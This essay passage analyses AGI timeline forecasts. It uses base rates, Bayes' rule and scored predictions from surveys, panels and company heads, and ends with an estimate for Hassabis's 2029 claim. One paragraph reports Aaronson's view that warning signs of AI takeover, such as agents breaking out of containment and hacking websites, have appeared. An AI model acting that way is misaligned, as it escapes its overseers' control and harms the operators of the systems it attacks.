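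McCarthy made the same distinction between conceptual breakthroughs and engineering in 1977. In a remark that Muehlhauser quotes, he said AI needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. The distinction fits Japan's Fifth Generation project well, since ICOT built its parallel machines roughly on schedule but did not achieve common-sense reasoning, which McCarthy had said nobody could schedule.

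It fits forecasts about copying a human brain less well. Armstrong and Sotala thought these were among the few forecasts to make a convincing case that the remaining work needed only effort, not new insights. They were referring to a published study, not Markram's timetable, but his very well-funded project attempted something similar and still missed its date.

Deep learning is the hardest case. In 1963 Shannon observed that simulated networks had at most a few thousand nerve cells, compared with his figure of ten billion for the brain. Even with ten billion components, he wrote, nobody would know how to connect them. He therefore expected little progress in the next decade or two. Researchers eventually solved the problem by letting networks adjust their own connections during training, and then using far more data and computing power. This took new ideas about training and network design,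 but researchers did not first have to work out how the brain is wired, and more computing achieved much of what people had expected to require insight.

The distinction is useful, but forecasters on both sides misjudged which kind of progress they needed. Optimists such as Simon and Lenat thought they had the main ideas and only had to extend them. Skeptics such as Dreyfus thought an entirely different kind of machine was needed, but learning programs and faster digital computers turned out to be enough. The boundary also moves, because once a method improves reliably with more computing, some problems that used to require a clever idea can be solved partly by spending more on computing. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof suggests this can happen even in mathematics, the field Armstrong and Sotala chose to illustrate insight.

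### Which forecasts suit expert judgement

Armstrong and Sotala list ten properties that make a task suitable for expert judgement. Nine of them are applied below to Gelernter's claim and to a present-day claim that AGI will arrive in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues report that the present-day claim comes from models that project trends in processing power, investment and training compute. The tenth property is whether the judgement concerns things or behaviour, and Armstrong and Sotala were unsure which applies to forecasts about AI.

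| Property that helps experts | Gelernter, 1960: number theory by 1963 | Computing-based models, 2026: AGI in the 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | None until the deadline | Frequent on the trends, none on AGI |
| Repetition | No | Yes for the trends, no for AGI |
| A problem that splits into parts | He gave a single overall date | Yes, though the last step is still one judgement |
| Objective analysis | Little, since "interesting" is a matter of taste | Yes for the trends, no for what counts as AGI |
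| Decision aids | None mentioned | The models themselves |
| Experts agree on what they see | He thought so | No |
| Stable conditions | No | No |
| A fairly predictable problem | No | Partly |
| Some error expected | Apparently not | Yes |

The computing-based models do better in most rows, but mainly because they deal with measurable trends. Anyone can compare companies' chip purchases with a model's projections each year, but nobody has ever checked the step from a given amount of computing to AGI. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that people in the same organisations who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Leading AI benchmarks also often stop giving useful feedback within two years of release, because the best systems score so highly that the tests can no longer show improvement.

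Experts can make their own task easier, though, by splitting a forecast into parts, practising on related questions that resolve soon, or writing down their criteria and using a simple model to apply them. In other fields, such models are often more accurate than the experts who supplied the criteria.

### Systems that improve with data and computing

Developers of systems that learn from data have a better basis for predicting a date than the builders of hand-made designs had. They can plot a language model's error in predicting text against the computing used to train it, and these relationships, known as scaling laws, have been fairly regular. Cyc's staff could count the statements in the program, but the count did not show how much common sense it had. In 1985, Lenat and colleagues concluded that machine learning had difficulty "scaling up" without a large base of knowledge about the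 world, which learning from text later supplied.

There is almost no evidence that this better basis has produced more accurate AGI dates. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of frontier laboratories now expect AGI within one to four years. It is too early to score those forecasts. The scored claims from before 2020 include only one dated AGI forecast by a founder of DeepMind or OpenAI. Legg made it in 2011, before deep learning's rapid progress began. Having a countable target also doesn't make a forecast accurate. De Garis could count neurons as easily as ICOT could count inferences, but he reached only 7% of his target.

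It is also much easier to pick the right approach afterwards. Muehlhauser cites a textbook history in which Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that simple neural networks had serious limits, and funding for such networks then dwindled to almost nothing. Someone ranking approaches by results in 1970 would probably have put these networks near the bottom. The successes are also too few to show why they succeeded. Deep Blue was largely hand-built and still improved with computing power, while language models had learning, computing power and enormous investment together.

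Three questions are still worth asking about any date that comes with a technical argument:

1. **What has the speaker measured?** Results on the kind of task in question are worth more than a count of rules, neurons or chips. If the speaker has measured something else, the link between the two needs its own evidence.
2. **What must someone still invent?** If the answer is "nothing", the speaker should be able to point to the same method working on problems like the remaining ones. Gelernter had geometry proofs and was promising number theory.
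3. **What would show that the schedule is slipping, and how soon?** Cyc's team could have watched whether new articles really did need fewer new common-sense entries. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar signs for people who expect a long wait, who should reconsider if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Someone who promises AGI in three years could put dates on the same milestones, and agree in advance that missing them counts against the promise.

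## Weighing an insider claim made today

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI may arrive in two to three years, according to Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*. His previous figure was three to five. Anyone who knows the history of such statements will be tempted to dismiss this one, usually by an argument like this:

1. For almost seventy years, insiders have kept saying that AGI is near.
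2. Every such claim with a deadline before 2026 was wrong.
3. Today's insiders are the same sort of people making the same sort of claim.
4. So they are probably wrong as well, and AGI is probably not near.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, wanted to treat statements by the heads of AI companies as weak evidence, citing Elon Musk, who has made promises about driverless Teslas nearly every year since 2015. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard the company heads' claims as marketing, and that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

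The first two premises are true. But the second would have been true however much the insiders knew.

### Why every early claim had to fail

Suppose someone says "AGI within ten years" every year from 1960 to 2025, which makes 66 claims. If AGI arrives in 2026, the claims from 2016 to 2025 come true and the other 56 fail. The speaker is right 10 times out of 66, or 15%, and could get that score without knowing anything about AI.

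At the end of 2025, in the same record, all 56 claims from 1960 to 2015 have reached their deadlines and failed. The ten that are about to come true are still open, so nobody can count them yet. The failure rate is 100% through the year before AGI arrives, just as it was in 1971.

The success rate depends only on the length of the forecast. Someone who said "within thirty years" every year would be right 30 times out of 66, but only three times with "within three years". So company heads who speak of two or three years are making a forecast that would have been wrong in almost every year since the field began. The easy answer, "not within ten years", would have been right 56 times.

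The record still contains some information about individuals. A forecaster who could see AGI coming in 2026 would have kept quiet until 2016, then made the claim ten times and been right every time. Someone with 56 failed claims evidently could not see it coming. Those failures are evidence against the person who made the claims, but it is hard to see why Herbert Simon's failed claims should count against Hassabis.

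Fifty-six failures are also less evidence than they seem. The ten-year periods that began in 1960 and 1961 overlap by nine years, and all the claims failed for the same reason, which is that AGI did not arrive between 1961 and 2025. Laplace's rule is a formula for the probability of an event that has not happened yet. If something has not happened in *n* years, and we start with no idea how likely it is in any one year, the chance that it happens in the next *k* years is *k* ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1). After 65 years without AGI, that gives 10 ÷ 76 = 13% for the next ten years and 3 ÷ 69 = 4% for the next three.

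Those figures are low but well above zero. They leave out everything learned about AI since 1961, so they are only a starting point.

### What a habit of announcing does to the odds

The last step of the argument goes from "insiders always say this" to "AGI is probably not near". Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence, shows what is wrong with it. Let "near" mean that AGI will arrive within the period claimed:

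P(near, given the claim) = P(claim if near) × P(near) ÷ [P(claim if near) × P(near) + P(claim if not near) × P(not near)]

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near, and an insider then announces that it is. If the insider would announce this 90% of the time when AGI is near and 60% of the time when it isn't, the listener's probability should rise to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. If the insider would announce it only 10% of the time when AGI isn't near, the probability should rise to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. The table adds two other speakers and shows what the listener should believe if each of them says nothing.

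| Announces if AGI is near | Announces if it isn't | Probability after an announcement | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 40% | 80% | 5% | 25% |

The speaker in the first row behaves the same way whether AGI is near or far, so the announcement is uninformative and the listener stays at 10% rather than going lower. An announcement should lower the listener's estimate only if the speaker resembles the one in the last row, who announces more often when AGI is far away. Such people may exist. A founder about to run out of money needs an exciting date more than one with a working product does, and Webmind published its date as it was going bankrupt. But a listener who drops from 10% to 1% after hearing Musk is treating him as a well-informed source who reliably says the opposite of the truth.

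The silence column is useful because if someone who often announces near-term AGI stops, or moves a date back, a listener can learn more from that change than from the earlier announcements.

Agreement between insiders adds less evidence than it appears to. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues observed in *AI 2027* (2025) that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In the second row of the table, the speaker is 1.5 times as likely to announce when AGI is near as when it isn't. Three independent speakers of that kind would multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and raise the listener's probability that AGI is near from 10% to 27%. But these three run competing companies, read the same research and raise money from many of the same investors, so their combined evidence is probably much closer to that of one announcement than of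 three.

A listener can tell a forecast from a habitual claim by checking whether the predicted wait shrinks as the years pass. In 2011, Shane Legg put even odds on AGI by 2028. In 2025, he gave a 50% chance of AGI in the next three years, according to a collection of predictions compiled by jessicata, a LessWrong writer who grades such claims every year. His predicted wait had fallen from 17 years to three over those 14 years. The commenter on the AGI essay noticed that the wait had not shrunk for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said two to three years in a podcast and was still saying so twenty months later.

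### Which past failures are comparable

The third premise puts today's insiders in the same reference class as earlier ones, meaning the set of past cases used to estimate how often such claims are wrong. Hassabis fits several such classes: everyone who has announced AGI since 1957, founders who made forecasts about their own machines, and heads of companies whose systems already work. The first two classes have terrible records, and the third hardly existed before 2020.

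In 2015, Matthews put worries about advanced AI in the same reference class as other enthusiasms of small groups of futurists, which he now regrets. He also reasoned that if the matter were serious, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for the shock. Neither was happening, but he now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it.

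Matthews's new rule, to trust the people who took AI seriously early, also has a weakness, because he chose the group after seeing it succeed. Its members' later forecasts are better evidence. Matthews reports that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about 2025 at the end of 2024, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the actual total is on track to reach $650 to $700 billion. But Matthews admires these forecasters and chose which ones to cite, so these examples are still selective.

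Surveys and forecasting panels avoid that problem because they record everyone's answer before the result is known. They also concern current technology, which makes them a fairer test of today's forecasters than predictions from 1960.

### What researchers expected of mathematics

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. The researchers had predicted a wait of about 29 years and the actual wait was under two, a wait ratio of roughly 17. Piet Hut's famously wrong prediction of a hundred-year wait for Go had a ratio of 5.3.

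The forecasts also didn't get closer to the actual date as the proof approached. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the answer in the 2023 round of the same survey as 27 years, which implies 2050. The typical date was therefore four years later than in the earlier round, though the 2023 round was held less than two years before the proof.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up to repeatedly ask the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports a figure of 20% for 2030.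 The 20% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.64, worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

LEAP's experts disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. The most optimistic quarter gave at least an even chance by 2030, while the most doubtful quarter gave 10% or less. Although the panel as a whole was badly surprised, a sizeable minority of its members were not.

Optimists could be wrong about the same event. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and none did, so his forecast scores 0.36. He was too early by less than a year and lost fewer points than the median expert, though the two scores are not strictly comparable because the forecasts set different deadlines.

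Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and was more hopeful than most of its members, yet he gave the mathematics only a 7% chance by December 2027. He says he went wrong partly because he thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In early 2025 he also couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

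In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, skeptics like him expected plenty of warning before an AI takeover. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium problems. Aaronson thinks those signs have now appeared, and he has no patience with people who respond by choosing a new sign. He has a point, since anyone who names a test in advance should change their mind when a machine passes it. But a machine can excel at mathematics and still lack some abilities that AGI requires, so a mathematical proof by an AI should raise a listener's probability that AGI is near without settling the matter.

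### Other forecasts that have come due

Mathematics was the extreme case. The table compares it with other forecasts for 2025 and 2026. LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software repairs. Task length in the fifth row is the time the work takes a person.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024: a famous open maths problem | About 2054 | September 2026 | Far too slow |
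| LEAP experts, 2025: the same, or substantial help | 20% by 2030 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd, 2025: FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd, 2025: LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Most forecasters: tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
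| 421 forecasters: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
| The same 421: three AI companies' annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any single human | By the end of 2025 | Mostly not | Too fast |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | Probably not | Too fast |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce | In 2025 | Graded a miss | Too fast |

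Epoch AI analysed the results of 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The results suggest that people with early AGI dates don't exaggerate everything. The group's median forecast for the FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They underestimated performance on professional hacking problems by 20 percentage points. Their forecasts were too high mainly on public opinion, where they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem and only about 0.6% did.

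Forecasters also underestimated benchmark progress in earlier years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 questions from a forecasting site that had offered prize money. The site's users expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing and in the number of research papers, and these errors roughly cancelled out. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

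Although other forecasts were too slow, Todd judges that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. That may matter more than all the benchmark results to someone who defines AGI as a machine that transforms the economy.

### What the company heads got wrong

Collections of individual statements give the opposite impression from the panels. jessicata found that the predictions about 2025 in her sample mostly overestimated AI, and attributed this partly to a selection effect. The only loud claim that AI Forecast Ledger has settled as a success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

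Todd's rule of thumb, that what company leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months, is more favorable to them. How well their individual claims hold up depends heavily on the wording.

Musk said in late 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. jessicata rates this mostly false, but notes that AI's abilities are too uneven for a clear verdict. If Greg Brockman of OpenAI is right that the AGI era began in September 2026, Musk allowed about 13 months for something that took about 21, a ratio of roughly 0.6. In 2025 he predicted that "digital superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, would arrive that year or "next year for sure", which means by the end of this month. His deadline moved back a year in about a year.

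Amodei's claim is harder to grade because he didn't specify whose code he meant. In early 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He probably meant code that somebody would pay for, since he was speaking about jobs, and a count of all lines produced anywhere could be inflated by a short script that prints millions of them. jessicata marked the claim false in that sense, and one reader linked to an assessment that it was untrue even at Anthropic. Another reader suspected that the true share was still fairly high, and higher in companies that do routine work. By Todd's rule of thumb, Amodei would count as roughly right if AI reached 90% by about September 2026.

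A larger claim from the same company can be checked within months. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this the only official AGI timeline from an AI company that its author knows of, restates it in testable terms and explains why it will probably fail. Anthropic's list of abilities includes matching Nobel Prize winners' intellectual abilities across most disciplines, and a fair grader should require every ability on the list. Lee notes that the investor's *State of AI Report* likewise counts its own predictions as correct only if they meet all their conditions.

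*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a more precise test of fast forecasts because it describes the period in detail. Todd estimates that actual progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue, however, exceeded the scenario's figure. The scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later, though people often score the title as a forecast of AGI in 2027.

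### Gary Marcus's record

Marcus has been the best-known critic of these claims, and he has mostly been right about the near future. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks he had set with Miles Brundage by the end of the year, and jessicata marks that prediction correct. After Astra was released in September 2026, he judged that it met one or two of them. His criticism is useful because he published the tasks before anyone built the systems they would be used to judge, but it would be better if someone else judged the results. One task is to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and a reader of jessicata's post thought that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, could probably pass it.

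Marcus's worst miss was calling Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy". Todd names Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the recent progress.

Marcus resembles the chess player David Levy, who won his ten-year bet but was wrong about the longer term. Marcus's count of one or two tasks out of ten is decent evidence that AGI had not arrived in September. It is much weaker evidence about 2029, because a similar list of failures a year before the Navier–Stokes proof would have made the proof seem remote too.

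### Adjusting Hassabis's two to three years

The first step is to write down what would make the claim false. Its three years run from October 2026 to October 2029. Hassabis said "may", which commits him to nothing, so a grader has to supply a probability, and "more likely than not" is the usual reading of a date from someone in his position. He has also been clearer than most about what he means by AGI. In 2025 he said that a system would have to invent its own scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did with relativity, and not just prove existing ones. Neither a solved Millennium problem nor Brockman's announcement meets that standard.

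Next, find the probability of AGI by late 2029 without using the claim. The available figures disagree:

| Basis | Chance by late 2029 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, after 70 years without AGI | 4% | Ignores everything known about AI |
| LEAP's median of 2050, with an equal chance each year | 8% | The panel answered in April and May 2026 |
| The 2023 survey of researchers | Up to 14% | A stricter standard, and now three years old |
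| LEAP's "rapid progress" scenario | 23% by 2030 | A reader disputes the figure |
| AI Futures Project's dates | Perhaps 40% | A guess from a forecast about programming |

The third row comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The researchers they surveyed gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 14% by 2029, but the right figure is lower because part of that 14% covered years that have already passed without such machines. The wording of the question also changed the answers, as it had in 2016. The 50% point was 17 years away when the question gave a probability and asked for a year, and 34 years away when it gave a year and asked for a probability.

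*Introducing LEAP* describes the scenario in the fourth row as one in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. A reader there objected that the summary seriously misreports the experts' answers. The last row starts from a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. This spring he moved his median date for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than give up its AI ones, from late 2029 to mid-2028. AGI would presumably come somewhat later, which is why the figure in that row is 40%.

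A starting figure of 15% is reasonable. That is nearly twice the 8% that LEAP's median implies, because surveys and panels have recently underestimated the pace of progress and LEAP's members answered before this autumn's results. Anyone who thinks the recent errors were limited to mathematics and programming could justifiably stay at 8%.

The next step is to estimate how much more likely Hassabis was to say this if AGI is near than if it isn't. His fairly stable date counts in his favour. In 2025 he said three to five years, which centres on 2029 or 2030, and two to three years from October 2026 centres on early 2029. But AI Forecast Ledger also lists a forecast of five to ten years from him, so the apparent stability depends on which statements one picks. He also leads a company that benefits from excitement about AI. And the LEAP experts had surely heard his earlier estimates, so the starting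 figure already reflects part of what he knows. A ratio of 2 seems about right, and anything from 1 to 4 is defensible.

Applying it means converting the probability to odds, multiplying, and converting back. A 15% chance is odds of 15 to 85. Doubling the odds gives 30 to 85, which is a probability of 30 ÷ 115, or 26%.

| Starting probability | Claim is worthless (ratio 1) | Modest evidence (ratio 2) | Good evidence (ratio 4) |
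|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 15% | 15% | 26% | 41% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 73% |

The central estimate is therefore about one in four by October 2029, but sensible people could end up anywhere from 5% to 73%, mostly because they start from different probabilities. Someone who starts at 5% and trusts Hassabis a great deal still ends up far below someone who starts at 40% and ignores him. This suggests that arguments about whether insiders are honest have had more attention than they deserve.

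A listener who wants a date can multiply the predicted wait by the error Todd found. If company leaders' promises take one to three times as long as predicted, Hassabis's two to three years becomes two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. The middle of his range is 2.5 years and the geometric mean of the multiplier is √(1 × 3), about 1.7, so the central estimate is early 2031. Todd calculated the multiplier from promises about six months ahead, most of them for things much smaller than AGI, and nobody knows whether it holds over several years. The pace of *AI 2027* would give a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.4. The founders' forecasts for their own machines would give a much larger one, though most of those founders had nothing that worked. The 2031 date also assumes that Hassabis has real information about timing, and someone who doubts that would do better to rely on the probabilities.

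The estimate also needs a revision date. By October 2027, Hassabis should be saying one to two years. If he still says two to three and doesn't explain what went slower than he expected, the ratio should drop towards 1, and the estimate should fall back to whatever the other evidence supports by then.
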